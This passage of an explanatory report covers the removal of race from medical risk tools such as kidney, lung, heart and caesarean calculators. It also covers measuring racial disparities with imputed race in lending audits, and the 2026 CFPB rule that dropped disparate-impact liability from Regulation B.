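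The data don't fully support that claim. Candidates who are not Black outnumber Black candidates by more than two to one, so if every additional kidney for a Black candidate had come from the other group, that group would have lost only about 2.4 transplants per 1,000 listings. Khazanchi himself cautions that more kidneys became available in those years, which could hide a loss of that size. The safest reading is that other patients were no less likely to get a kidney than before, but may have gained less from the larger supply than they would have without the credits.

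### Who did not get a credit

Hospitals need an old blood test to prove that the equation delayed someone. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed up the 274 Black patients at one transplant centre who were eligible for a credit.

| What happened | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received a credit | 109 |
| Lacked the required laboratory records | 104 |
| Had already had a transplant | 26 |
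| Had come off the waiting list | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

Almost as many patients lacked the records needed for a credit as received one. The credits ranged from one month to 21 years. Patients who received no credit were more likely to have only recent blood tests from a dialysis clinic, which cannot show how well their kidneys worked before dialysis.

The same pattern appears nationally. Glasgow (2026), in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting*, describes research by Jesse Schold, a professor of transplant surgery at the University of Colorado. In the policy's first year, 32 percent of Black candidates' listings received a credit, and candidates with a credit were significantly more likely to get a kidney from a deceased donor. The share varied between transplant centres. Schold thinks some centres may have been better at finding old results,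 and that patients with better access to care had more of them.

Khazanchi raises the same concern in Oza's report. The policy favours people who saw doctors regularly in the years before they joined the list, and some gaps may be getting slightly worse for people who became very ill very quickly. A Black patient who first saw a doctor when his kidneys failed probably lost the most from poor access to care, but he gets no credit because nobody tested his blood early enough for the equation to have delayed him.

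The network has since tightened the rules, starting 10 September 2025 (OPTN notice, 2025). Hospitals must now write down how they confirm each candidate's race and which records they will search, and tell every candidate whether they found evidence for a credit. The rules still cannot help patients who were never tested or whose old tests no longer exist.

### Lawsuits over the old equation

Several patients have sued over the delays. In Welch's case, a federal judge in Tennessee refused to order the defendants to stop using the multiplier because they had already stopped. The judge ruled for UNOS on the claim under Title VI, the federal law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, but allowed the Title VI claim against Welch's hospital to continue. In *Anthony Randall v. United Network*, a California case against UNOS and the hospital Cedars-Sinai, the judge ruled that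 Randall had not sued too late. Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the court was considering whether he could also sue on behalf of other patients.

That same month, a judge in Georgia refused to dismiss a Black veteran's Title VI suit against UNOS, according to *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit* (Caulder, 2026). Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* reports that UNOS has argued in a proposed class action that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated kidney function. The waiting-time rule that the court quotes in Welch's case set only the threshold of 20 and left the method to hospitals. That may not excuse UNOS, which also ran the software that accepted the race-adjusted numbers.

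### Lung function

Doctors compare a spirometer reading with the amount of air they would expect someone of the same age, sex and height to blow out. The older reference values also depended on race and were 10 to 15 percent lower for Black patients and 4 to 6 percent lower for Asian patients. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society and the European Respiratory Society endorsed a single set of values, GLI Global, which averages across racial groups.

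Suppose, with invented numbers, that under the old values the expected result was 4.0 litres for a white man and 3.5 for a Black man of the same age and height, and that under the new values it is 3.75 for both. Suppose also that a doctor investigates any result below 80 percent of the expected one.

| Patient | Measured | Old result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black man | 2.9 litres | 83% | 77% |
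| White man | 3.1 litres | 78% | 83% |

The test now indicates a possible lung problem in the Black man and no longer indicates one in the white man, though neither man's breathing has changed. Both changes matter because employers, insurers and surgeons also use the result. In the next table, the diagnoses come from the NYC Health Department and the projections come from studies that Horsfall and colleagues review.

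| Decision | Projected effect of the new values |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Up to 1 million more Black Americans with a recognised lung problem |
| Lung transplant | Black and Asian candidates wait 4.3 days less, white and Hispanic candidates 1.1 days more |
| Disability compensation | Eligibility for payments doubles among Black adults and falls by 25 percent among white adults |
| Jobs with a lung test, such as firefighting | More Black applicants fail and fewer white applicants do |
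| Lung cancer surgery | Surgeons refer 53 percent of Black patients instead of 79 percent |

Transplant waits are projected to change by only days. The effects on compensation are much larger, and they reverse the results of rulings like the one against Black asbestos workers in Baltimore. Some white workers will lose payments. They should lose them only if their lung function has not declined, which cannot be determined from an average for all races.

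The projection for surgery is the most worrying. Removing part of a lung can cure an early cancer, but the patient has to be able to breathe with what remains. Raising the expected value makes a Black patient's lungs look weaker, so a surgeon may decide that the operation is too dangerous. The figures come from a study of how American surgeons might react to the new values in hypothetical cases. In practice, a surgeon can also order an exercise test. If the new values predict deaths after surgery better than the old ones did, some of the lost operations would have been too risky anyway. Otherwise, Black patients will lose a chance of a cure because of a change meant to help them. The study can't settle this because it didn't include any real operations.

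Horsfall and colleagues also list higher life insurance premiums among the possible harms. The same lower reading therefore hurts people who have to prove they are healthy, though it helps those who have to prove an illness. A hospital could use one set of values for diagnosis and judge fitness for surgery or work another way, for example by testing what the person can do.

Durham points out that race adjustment is still used in spirometry, and that the American Thoracic Society's endorsement of removing it is only a recommendation. Khazanchi wants a remedy, similar to the waiting-time credits, for workers whose compensation depended on the old lung values. Missing records would be a problem here too, perhaps a worse one, since many of the tests are decades old.

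### Heart disease risk

The American Heart Association published the PREVENT equations, which do not use race, in 2023. They replaced equations from 2013 that had separate formulas for Black and white adults. PREVENT adds kidney function to the usual inputs, such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol, and predicts heart failure as well as heart attacks and strokes. The American guideline on high blood pressure adopted the equations in August 2025, and a cholesterol guideline followed in March 2026.

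The old equations overestimated risk for most patients. Horsfall and colleagues report that a 2018 revision based on more diverse data was much more accurate, especially for Black Americans, and narrowed the gap between Black and white patients in statin recommendations. The revision kept race as an input, so newer data can narrow a gap even when the equations include race.

PREVENT gives most people lower scores than the 2013 equations did, so fewer people qualify for treatment at any fixed threshold. In 2024, the physician James Diao and his colleagues projected that, at the thresholds then in force, the switch would reduce the number of Americans taking statins or eligible for them by about 14 million. The switch would affect a larger share of Black adults than of white adults. The researchers estimated that the loss of statins and blood pressure drugs could lead to about 107,000 more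 heart attacks and strokes over ten years, or fewer than one for every hundred people affected.

Removing race probably accounts for only a small part of this. PREVENT also used data from more recent patients and different inputs, and Coots and colleagues estimated that race rarely changes a statin decision. The projection also depends on the treatment threshold, which a guideline can lower when it adopts the lower scores, so that some or all of the 14 million people would qualify again. If PREVENT's risk estimates are accurate, many of them also had less to gain from a statin than their doctors thought.

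Doctors can add a deprivation index for the patient's zip code, which raises the scores of people in poor areas. Because many American neighbourhoods are segregated, this may restore some of the race variable's effect. With this tool, a higher score leads to more care. But the index is optional, so two clinics can give the same patient different scores.

The 2021 kidney equation, which omits race, gives Black patients lower estimates of kidney function, and PREVENT predicts higher heart risk when kidney function is worse. Comparing Black patients' heart scores before and after the switch to PREVENT therefore measures the combined effect of removing race from the kidney and heart equations.

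### Birth after a caesarean

In December 2021, the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists endorsed the revised caesarean calculator, which uses high blood pressure instead of race. A healthy Black woman now gets the same score as a white woman with the same history. Black women's average score will probably stay somewhat lower than white women's, because chronic high blood pressure is more common among Black women in the United States.

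Removing race from the calculator for vaginal birth after caesarean is the easiest of these changes to defend, because the new version predicts about as well as the old one. Women with high blood pressure are the most likely to lose, because they now get a lower estimated chance of success whatever their race. The possible benefit is large, since American women have about 517,000 repeat caesareans a year and a successful vaginal birth carries less risk of bleeding, infection and surgical complications.

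Most of the evidence for the new version is about its accuracy. To show that it helped, researchers would need to know whether more Black and Hispanic women attempted a vaginal birth after 2021, how many succeeded, and how many had complications. Those figures would still be hard to interpret, because doctors who stopped using the old calculator may have changed their counselling for other reasons. Even without a calculator, doctors can discourage women from attempting a vaginal birth.

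### Evidence across many tools

Tipton, Leas and Flores (2023) screened 11,500 papers and kept 58 for *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health*, a review commissioned by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Seventeen of the papers examined whether a tool widened or narrowed racial gaps, and 44 tested ways to repair a tool; three did both. The eight kinds of repair included removing race and adding race.

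Fourteen of the 18 tools in the first group did not use race. Eleven of the 17 studies found that a tool preserved or widened racial gaps, five found that it narrowed them, and one found no gap with or without the tool. Three of the five studies that found narrower gaps examined tools that did use race, two for prostate cancer and one for allocating kidneys. This does not show that using race generally narrows gaps, because the group excludes the race-adjusted kidney and lung equations, which the reviewers discussed with the repairs.

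Race-blind tools had very different effects. Before American hospitals adopted a race-blind score for allocating donated lungs, 43.8 percent of Black patients and 30.8 percent of white patients died or became too ill for a transplant within three years of joining the list. Afterwards the figures were 14.0 and 13.3 percent. Other changes in care may have contributed, but this is one of the few comparisons in the review that counts deaths and serious illness among real patients. Hospitals also considered using race-blind illness scores to ration intensive care in emergencies. All three studies of these scores found that they overestimated Black patients' risk of dying compared with white patients'. Since the rationing plans favoured patients with better chances of survival, the error would have lowered Black patients' priority.

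Tipton and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate in 12 of the 17 studies and high in the other five. Twelve of the studies were modelling exercises. Horsfall and colleagues note that the review called for researchers to observe patient outcomes instead of running more simulations. They also describe later guidance in which a panel of 14 experts warned against removing race from a tool before checking how this would affect accuracy and fairness in that particular use.

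Nobody can convert the number of reclassified patients into a number of lives. The million projected lung diagnoses, for example, would include people who benefit from treatment, people whose lungs are small but healthy, and people whose doctors would have found the disease anyway. Researchers also cannot tell from a projection which formula is right unless they can compare both with a direct measurement or a later outcome. Even for kidneys, where the evidence is best, the national study counted transplants, not deaths. Durham reports that no database records how many Black patients died because of the old equation, either on the waiting list or before they reached it.

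Hospitals have changed their practice faster than researchers have measured the results. The NYC Health Department reports that seven of the health systems in its coalition, CERCA, ended race adjustment in one of the three tools it had singled out. The coalition's ten members set up seven teams to work on the caesarean calculator, six on the kidney equation and three on lung function. They also promised to measure the effect on patients and to reach people whose care the old tools had delayed. But the successes listed first in the evaluation are changes in practice, advocacy and more than $3 million raised for hospitals that serve poorer patients.

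KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (6 November 2026) describes a growing number of medical specialties and institutions that have moved away from race-based tools. But by Durham's count, in March 2025 race or ethnicity still affected the use of 15 medicines, five medical devices, five laboratory tests, one type of therapy and dozens of risk calculators.

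## How to measure a disparity when race is not recorded

The US transplant network could return lost waiting time to Black patients, and researchers could show that a race-blind breast cancer model underestimated Black women's risk, only because the records listed race. Researchers can still measure a disparity after race is removed from a model's inputs, as long as the records contain race and they are allowed to compare it with the scores. Removing race from the records as well hides the disparity.

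In the altered screening example, among people whose inputs look low-risk, 5 of 500 in group A and 32 of 800 in group B have the disease. A race-blind model fitted to these records gives all 1,300 people a score of 2.8 percent, their overall rate (37 of 1,300), and passes a calibration check on the whole population. Only a check by group shows that the real risk is 1 percent in group A and 4 percent in group B.

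### An audit when race is known

An auditor needs each person's race, their score, the decision, and what happened afterwards. The usual first step is to calculate what lenders call the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by another's. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, calculated it for 54,248 mortgage applications in Los Angeles in 2023. Mortgages are an exception in American lending because federal law requires lenders to record race. Black applicants were approved at 86.9 percent of the rate for white applicants, Asian applicants at 99.1 percent, and Hispanic applicants at 100.3 percent.

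The ratio shows a gap but not its cause, which might be discrimination or a difference in income and debt. Comparing default rates can also mislead. Suppose a lender estimates risk perfectly and accepts everyone whose risk of default is below 10 percent. If most accepted applicants in group A have a risk of 2 percent and most in group B have a risk of 8 percent, group B will default more often even though the lender applied the same rule to both.

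A calibration check avoids this problem by comparing people with the same score. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited 79,251 personal loans that a large online platform made in 2019. The lender had no race data, so the audit used estimates of race. The lender also withheld its risk scores, so the researchers rebuilt a race-blind model from the same inputs. The model was well calibrated for white, Asian and Hispanic borrowers but underestimated how often Black borrowers would default. As with breast cancer, overall accuracy hardly reflected this error, since adding race raised the AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667.

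In lending, however, underestimating risk helps the borrower. If a lender sets interest rates according to risk, loans to every group should be about equally profitable. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 percent a year, compared with 8.3 to 8.8 percent for the other racial groups, so Black borrowers were paying less than their risk implied. The researchers estimate that adding race to the model would lower Black applicants' approval rate by 3 percentage points and raise their average interest rate by 0.8 points.

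The rebuilt model might differ from the real one, but among borrowers the lender charged the same rate, Black borrowers also defaulted more often than white borrowers. The profit test covers only loans the lender made, so a lender that turned away minority applicants at random and priced the remaining loans fairly would pass it.

Sensitivity is harder to check in lending than in medicine. The lending equivalent is, among applicants who would have repaid, the share whom the lender approved, but nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Medical auditors can calculate sensitivity if they also follow up the patients whom the model cleared.

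If the label is biased, all these checks are too. For example, the hospital tool that predicted spending instead of illness would have passed a calibration check by race.

### Looking for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap

If the audit finds a gap, developers can look for a model that predicts about as well with a smaller gap. Lenders call this a less discriminatory algorithm. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how American lenders search for one. Most described "drop-one" analysis, in which the developer refits the model without each input in turn. A few firms trained thousands of candidates with different inputs and settings, then chose the one with the smallest gap among those that performed within 1 or 2 percent of the best.

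Here are invented results for one lender.

| Model | AUC | Approval-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.750 | 78% |
| Best model with one input removed | 0.748 | 81% |
| Best of 5,000 candidates, within 1 percent of the original AUC | 0.744 | 89% |

A lender that accepts no loss of accuracy will keep the original model no matter how long it searches. The developers use race only to choose among finished models, so each candidate remains race-blind. They should measure the chosen model's gap again on new records, because the smallest of 5,000 measured gaps is partly due to chance.

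A new model can improve the approval ratio but worsen calibration, or the reverse. The online lender's model already underestimated Black borrowers' risk, so a replacement that lowered their risk scores further could improve the ratio while making the predictions less accurate for them.

### Imputing race from a name and an address

Lenders outside the mortgage market usually have no record of applicants' race, so auditors use imputed race, a statistical estimate. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which starts from census data on the racial mix of people with a given surname and updates it using the person's address:

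P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ [sum over all groups r′ of P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

Here r is a racial group, s is a surname and g is an area. P(g | r) is the share of all people in group r who live in area g.

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. One of them lives in a census tract, a small area with a few thousand residents, that holds 0.04 percent of all Black adults and 0.01 percent of all white adults. Multiplying the surname probability by the tract's share of each group gives 0.5 × 0.0004 = 0.0002 for Black and 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00005 for white. The estimated chance that the person is Black is the first product divided by the sum of the two, 0.0002 ÷ 0.00025, or 80 percent.

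Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) adds first names in the same way. If this person's first name is twice as common among white adults as among Black adults, the odds of being Black fall from 4:1 to 2:1, and the estimated probability falls to 67 percent.

Both methods assume that names and addresses are unrelated among people of the same race. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) gives three reasons this may be false: relatives often live near one another; some surnames are more common among wealthier people, who live in wealthier areas; and groups within one category, such as Indian and Chinese Americans, have different surnames and live in different places. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) cites researchers who think the categories are too limited to reveal every group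 that experiences a distinct disparity.

### How errors change the measured gap

Suppose a lender refuses 30 percent of group B and 20 percent of group A, a gap of 10 points. If a fifth of the people coded as B really belong to A, the refusal rate among those coded as B is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 20 = 28 percent, and the gap appears to be 8 points. If a fifth of the people coded as A also turn out to belong to B, the refusal rate among those coded as A is 22 percent, and the gap appears to be 6 points.

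This calculation assumes that people whose race the method gets wrong are typical of their real group. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested what happens when they are not in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. They took the names, addresses and self-reported race of 1.85 million voters in 100 ZIP codes from North Carolina's voter register. They gave each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age group and sex in the same ZIP code, and used BIFSG to assign each voter the most likely race.

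Of the voters coded as Black, 74 percent were Black and 22 percent were white. The method also coded 32 percent of all Black voters as white. The 74 percent accuracy figure excludes those voters because it covers only people coded as Black.

The table gives each group's average monthly premium minus white voters' average, in dollars. For the middle column, the researchers assigned every voter the average premium for their real group, then regrouped the voters by imputed race. This isolates the effect of mixing the groups.

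| Group | Self-reported race | Effect of mixing alone | Imputed race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |

Mixing alone shrank every gap, as in the invented example. With the voters' own premiums, the estimated Asian and Hispanic gaps were slightly smaller than the real ones, but the estimated Black gap was 29 percent larger. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the estimated Black gap was still too large, at $2.27 compared with a real gap of $1.74.

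The measured Black gap grew because the method's errors depended on where people lived. BIFSG codes people as Black partly because they live in heavily Black areas. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had beyond what the state's racial mix would predict, BIFSG coded about 122 more people as Black. Adjusting for income, poverty and unemployment reduced this to about 118, so neighbourhood wealth explains some of the pattern. Premiums also tended to be higher in heavily Black areas, so BIFSG disproportionately coded people in high-premium ZIP codes as Black, whatever their race.

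Premiums in this study depended only on ZIP code, age and sex, so errors related to location mattered more than they would if a person's own finances affected the price. In other data, BISG has erred in both directions. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* cites research in which BISG exaggerated racial gaps in mortgage data. Fisher and colleagues cite a study of small-business loans in which BISG underestimated the approval gap, at 1.4 points instead of 2.3.

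In 2013 US agencies used imputed race in a case against Ally, a car lender, and ordered it to pay $80 million to customers. Republican staff of a congressional committee later called the method "junk science". The North Carolina results support a narrower criticism, that an imputed gap can be too large or too small, though it is still a good reason to investigate.

### Corrections and their assumptions

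A common remedy is to use the probabilities directly instead of assigning each person to one group. Someone with an 80 percent chance of belonging to group B counts as 0.8 of a person in B and 0.2 of a person in A. This accounts for the uncertainty about each person's group but can shrink the measured gap even more. Suppose a lender refuses 30 percent of applicants in B and 20 percent in A, a real gap of 10 points. Among 1,000 applicants with an 80 percent chance of being in B, it refuses 28 percent, and among 1,000 with a 20 percent chance, it refuses 22 percent. The weighted refusal rates are 26.8 percent for B and 23.2 percent for A, a gap of 3.6 points, compared with 6 when the auditor assigns everyone to their likelier group.

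Regressing refusals on the probabilities can recover the real gap. When the chance of being in B rises from 20 to 80 percent, the refusal rate rises by 6 points, so a rise from 0 to 100 percent implies a gap of 10 points. This requires that names and addresses affect the decision only through race. If the lender also added 3 points to the refusal rate of everyone with an 80 percent chance of being in B, because of where they live, the real gap would be 11.8 points but the regression would give an estimate of 15.

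Fisher and colleagues tested this approach on the Los Angeles mortgages. Weighting by standard BISG probabilities gave a typical error of 10.6 percentage points in the ratio of Black to white approval rates, enough to make the true ratio of 86.9 percent look close to parity. A regression with better starting probabilities cut the error to 2.2 points. The starting probabilities mattered because mortgage applicants differ from the local population: Hispanic people were 45 percent of residents but 17 percent of applicants. The public data contain no surnames, so the researchers drew them at random according to race. This guaranteed that surnames had no effect of their own on approval, which might not be true of real applications.

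In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) use a weaker assumption that allows address to affect the outcome directly. They assume only that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place with the same recorded characteristics. Their method, BIRDiE, then compares people with different surnames within each area. In North Carolina's voter file, the share registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher among Black voters than among white voters. Weighting by BISG probabilities gave an estimate of 24.1 points, and BIRDiE gave 48.5.

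Researchers can use BIRDiE to study racial disparities in records such as those of the US tax agency, which does not collect race. But its assumption fails if a decision-maker discriminates based on names, and the assumption is doubtful where a racial category combines very different groups. For example, an Asian American named Gupta is likely to have a higher income than the average Asian American.

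A guarantee that doesn't depend on why the guesses are wrong would be safer. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, prove that a model's calibration error for the real group is at most its error for the imputed group plus

the smaller of e and √(m × e)

where e is the share of people whose membership of the group the method gets wrong and m is the model's mean squared error. In the North Carolina data, e for Black voters is 13.6 percent. If m is 0.09, the formula adds 0.11. The paper averages a group's errors over the whole population, so for Black voters, who are 23 percent of it, 0.11 allows an average error of 47 percentage points per person. That guarantee is nearly worthless. If e were 1 percent, the allowance would be about 4 points. The bound is therefore useful mainly when the imputation is almost perfect, and someone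 with race data still has to measure e.

Another option is for an organisation that holds race data to train the imputation model for those that don't. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2022) show in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* that, to equalise error rates between groups, this model's estimates must be right on average among the people whom each candidate predictive model misjudges, but can be wrong for individuals. They prove that a perfect version exists if race and the outcome are unrelated among people whose other inputs match. The breast cancer data don't meet this condition, because race still predicted cancer after accounting for the other inputs. Equalising approval rates doesn't require it, since those rates don't depend on the outcome.

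### How lenders run their testing programmes

Everyone Black and colleagues interviewed at lenders subject to fair lending law described a compliance team. The team first ranks models by how directly they affect customers. It then reviews the inputs, removes protected attributes and obvious proxies, and fully compares results by group only for the riskiest models, such as those that set approvals or prices. To estimate race, these teams generally use BISG. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published an assessment of the method in 2014, which lenders took as a sign that regulators would accept it.

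Regulators did not specify how to measure disparity or how large a gap required action, so practice varied widely. One lender judged a model low-risk if the predicted differences in default between groups were no larger than the past ones. Another often skipped statistical tests of ordinary credit models, partly because its staff did not know what they would change in response to the results. Most tests covered only race and sex, although the law also protects other characteristics.

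Many lenders keep race data from their model developers so that nobody can put it in a model. At some, the developers can't see the test results either. One engineer said developers were told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Cautious lawyers also rule out most methods that use race during training, which leaves drop-one analysis as the main repair. Several interviewees thought it no longer worked for complex models because the remaining inputs can replace the one removed.

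The compliance team usually advises, and business managers decide. The managers may reject a less discriminatory model because it would cost money, and some lenders accept no loss of performance. One vendor pointed out that lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5 or 5 percent before retraining it, but may refuse a smaller loss that would narrow a racial gap.

The interviewees said regulators' routine inspections, more than lawsuits, kept the work going. Black and colleagues did not interview anyone from a small lender, and some participants may have made their programmes sound better than they were. The study describes practice before the CFPB stopped pursuing cases based only on statistical evidence, so lenders may now test less.

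### Objections to recording race

Collecting race would remove the need for imputation, but an employee with access could use the data to discriminate, a hacker could steal it, or a company could use it for another purpose. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) notes that EU data protection law restricts the collection of data on racial or ethnic origin, and that some people withhold personal details because they fear discrimination.

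Voluntary reporting lets people choose whether to state their race, but it can distort the audit. Suppose a lender refuses 30 percent of Black applicants and 20 percent of white applicants. Applicants with weak finances may expect a refusal and be less willing to state their race. If 40 percent of refused Black applicants and 60 percent of approved ones answered, the refusal rate among those who did would be 22 percent. If white applicants' answers were unrelated to the result, the measured gap would be 2 points instead of 10. Voluntary answers can still help auditors correct imputed race, as researchers did with members of a national health plan who had reported their race.

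Imputation also raises privacy problems, because it assigns a race to people who never agreed to give one and who usually have no chance to correct it. It also gives institutions less reason to ask people their race. Black and colleagues think that lenders have some legal room to collect self-reported race and avoid doing so partly because regulators accept BISG.

The fear of misuse is most serious when the organisation making the decisions also holds the data. Xin and colleagues describe a British government proposal for trusted third parties to hold demographic data and run the tests, so that an insurer would never see any customer's race. This arrangement still needs limits on what the third party reports back. One lender in the interviews had a tool that estimated a model's bias without showing race to the model's developers. The lender capped how often they could use it, because after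 enough runs they could work out the race data from the results.

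## What the law allows and what it can still challenge

If an audit finds a racial gap in a model's results, the law determines whether anyone can make the lender or hospital act on it. American law recognises two kinds of discrimination claim, which give developers different incentives. In a disparate treatment claim, a person alleges that somebody treated them differently because of their race. Using race as a variable comes close to admitting this, so developers have a strong reason to leave it out. In a disparate impact claim, a person alleges that a neutral practice burdens one group more without sufficient justification, and does not have to show intent.

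The second kind of claim goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black applicants at a much higher rate, and the company could not show that the requirements had anything to do with the work. The Supreme Court ruled against the company without finding that it had meant to exclude anyone.

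| Practice | Disparate treatment claim | Disparate impact claim |
|---|---|---|
| A credit score subtracts points for Black applicants | Yes | Yes |
| A lender adds an input in order to reject Black applicants | Yes, with proof of the motive | Yes |
| A race-blind model gives an input extra weight because it is linked to race | No | Yes, unless the user can justify the model |
| A race-blind hospital tool predicts spending instead of illness | No | Yes, where the law allows such claims |

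If courts and agencies enforce only the ban on disparate treatment, the practices in the last two rows become very hard to challenge. Fairness through unawareness would then be enough to satisfy the law: a developer could delete the race variable and comply, whatever effects the model had.

### Race in American credit scores

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and added race two years later. The detailed requirements are in Regulation B, which the CFPB administers and most recently amended in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). A lender may use age in a statistically sound credit score, but "no other prohibited basis may be used as a variable", and race is a prohibited basis.

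An American lender therefore cannot follow Manski's argument for using every informative input. The online lender whose model underestimated Black borrowers' defaults could not legally have corrected the error by adding race, so the ban probably helped its Black applicants.

Regulation B also generally bans asking applicants about their race, but any lender may ask in order to test its own compliance. Congress encouraged such self-tests in 1996 by letting lenders keep the results confidential if they correct the problems they find. But the protection covers only tests that create new information, such as sending trained testers to apply in person. It does not cover statistical analysis of existing loan files, so a lender that audits its model with imputed race may be creating evidence that could be used against it.

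Until 2026, Regulation B also recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". A practice with a disproportionately negative effect could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less unequal means. The lender in the last section whose model had an approval-rate ratio of 78 percent could have answered a claim by showing that the model predicted default. An applicant could then have pointed to the alternative model, which had a ratio of 89 percent and an AUC of 0.744, compared with 0.750 for the lender's model. The two sides would have disputed whether the alternative met the lender's need "as well".

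### The 2026 rule

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a final rule, effective 21 July, that removed the effects test and added a sentence stating that the act does not provide for one. The agency acted under an April 2025 executive order to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed to the proposal, and adopted it unchanged.

On 14 July 2025, the OCC, the US agency that supervises national banks, marked every reference to disparate impact for removal from its examiners' handbook, *Fair Lending* (2023). Pressure on lenders to test their models had come mainly from routine inspections, so some of it was gone a year before the rule took effect.

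The legal case for the rule rests on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" race. When the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), it relied on a phrase about consequences, the ban on acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The CFPB points out that the credit act has no such phrase. When the Federal Reserve wrote the effects test into Regulation B in 1977, it relied entirely on congressional reports, including a 1976 Senate report in which the committee said courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices. Supporters of the rule object that Congress does not vote on committee reports.

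Opponents have a good answer from the same Supreme Court decision, which also allowed disparate impact claims under a neighbouring section of the Fair Housing Act. That section covers home loans and says only that lenders may not "discriminate" because of race. The agency responds that the section is next to an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination, whereas the credit act's exemptions only permit open uses of traits such as age. Opponents also note that punitive damages under the credit act depend partly on how far a violation was "intentional", which seems to assume that some violations are not. The agency says the word could distinguish between degrees of intent, such as deliberate and reckless conduct.

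Lower court decisions give both sides only limited support. By the agency's count, two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate impact claims under the credit act with little analysis, and two others have assumed the act allows them without deciding. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. The textual argument for the rule is serious, but the neighbouring section of the Fair Housing Act makes the argument's success far from certain.

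### Whether disparate impact pushes lenders to balance by race

Supporters also argue that the effects test caused the discrimination it was meant to prevent. A lender that fears a lawsuit over unequal results has to examine its results by race and may change its policy to make them more equal. Justice Antonin Scalia made this argument about employers in 2009, writing that disparate impact places "a racial thumb on the scales". The CFPB adds that lenders may avoid new methods that would widen access to credit if they cannot predict the effect on each group. *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), a post on the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, presents the rule as a return to statutory text and firm evidence at a time when more lenders use algorithms to judge applicants.

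The National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) objects that the agency could not give one concrete example of the harms it described. Other opponents argue that a loan to one applicant does not take a loan from another, whereas college applicants compete for limited places.

The interviews by Black and colleagues support part of each position. Some lenders do compare racial gaps when choosing among candidate models, which is what worries the agency. But the models they choose are still race-blind, and some lenders refuse to give up any accuracy for a smaller gap, so any pressure from disparate impact to balance by race has not been very strong.

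The agency expects lenders to save money on testing and auditing their models. It concedes that some consumers may be refused credit or pay more, but says other laws will limit the harm. It also says it lacks the data to estimate either effect. One commenter saw a contradiction, because lenders will save little if other laws still require testing, and can save a lot only if they stop protecting applicants. The agency replied that lenders may still save on inspections.

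### When a substitute for race is illegal

Under the 2026 rule, a neutral input can still be illegal if it serves as a proxy for a protected trait "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people. This definition is much narrower than the ones researchers use. The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz count a neutral practice as proxy discrimination, regardless of intent, if it is useful to the decision-maker partly because it affects one group more.

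In the worked example, x gained extra weight when the developer deleted race. Prince and Schwarcz would probably call this proxy discrimination, because the extra weight is useful only for x's link to the group. Under the 2026 rule, the extra weight is legal unless an applicant can prove that the lender wanted that result. That is hard to prove when software found the weight by itself, because there are no emails showing a motive.

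The word "advantaging" could also create legal risk for lenders who want to narrow a racial gap. The simulated hiring model that favoured long hair to select more women deliberately used a neutral trait as a stand-in for sex. A credit model that used a stand-in for race to approve more minority applicants could fall under the new definition. Dropping an input because it widens the gap is easier to defend, because the lender adds no substitute for race. The rule does not mention either case.

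Lenders asked the agency to confirm that they could keep using imputed race to check their results for racial gaps, but it declined. It said the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority over other anti-discrimination laws. It also left courts to decide whether statistics alone can support a claim of disparate treatment. A cautious lender could conclude that it is safer not to check, because it would be hard to show that the lender intended a gap it had never measured.

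The rule also bars for-profit lenders from choosing participants in special purpose credit programmes by race, colour, national origin or sex. These programmes offer loans to a group that would otherwise be refused or charged more, and companies could previously limit them by race. The CFPB suggests that lenders redesign them around economic disadvantage, and expects fewer programmes to exist.
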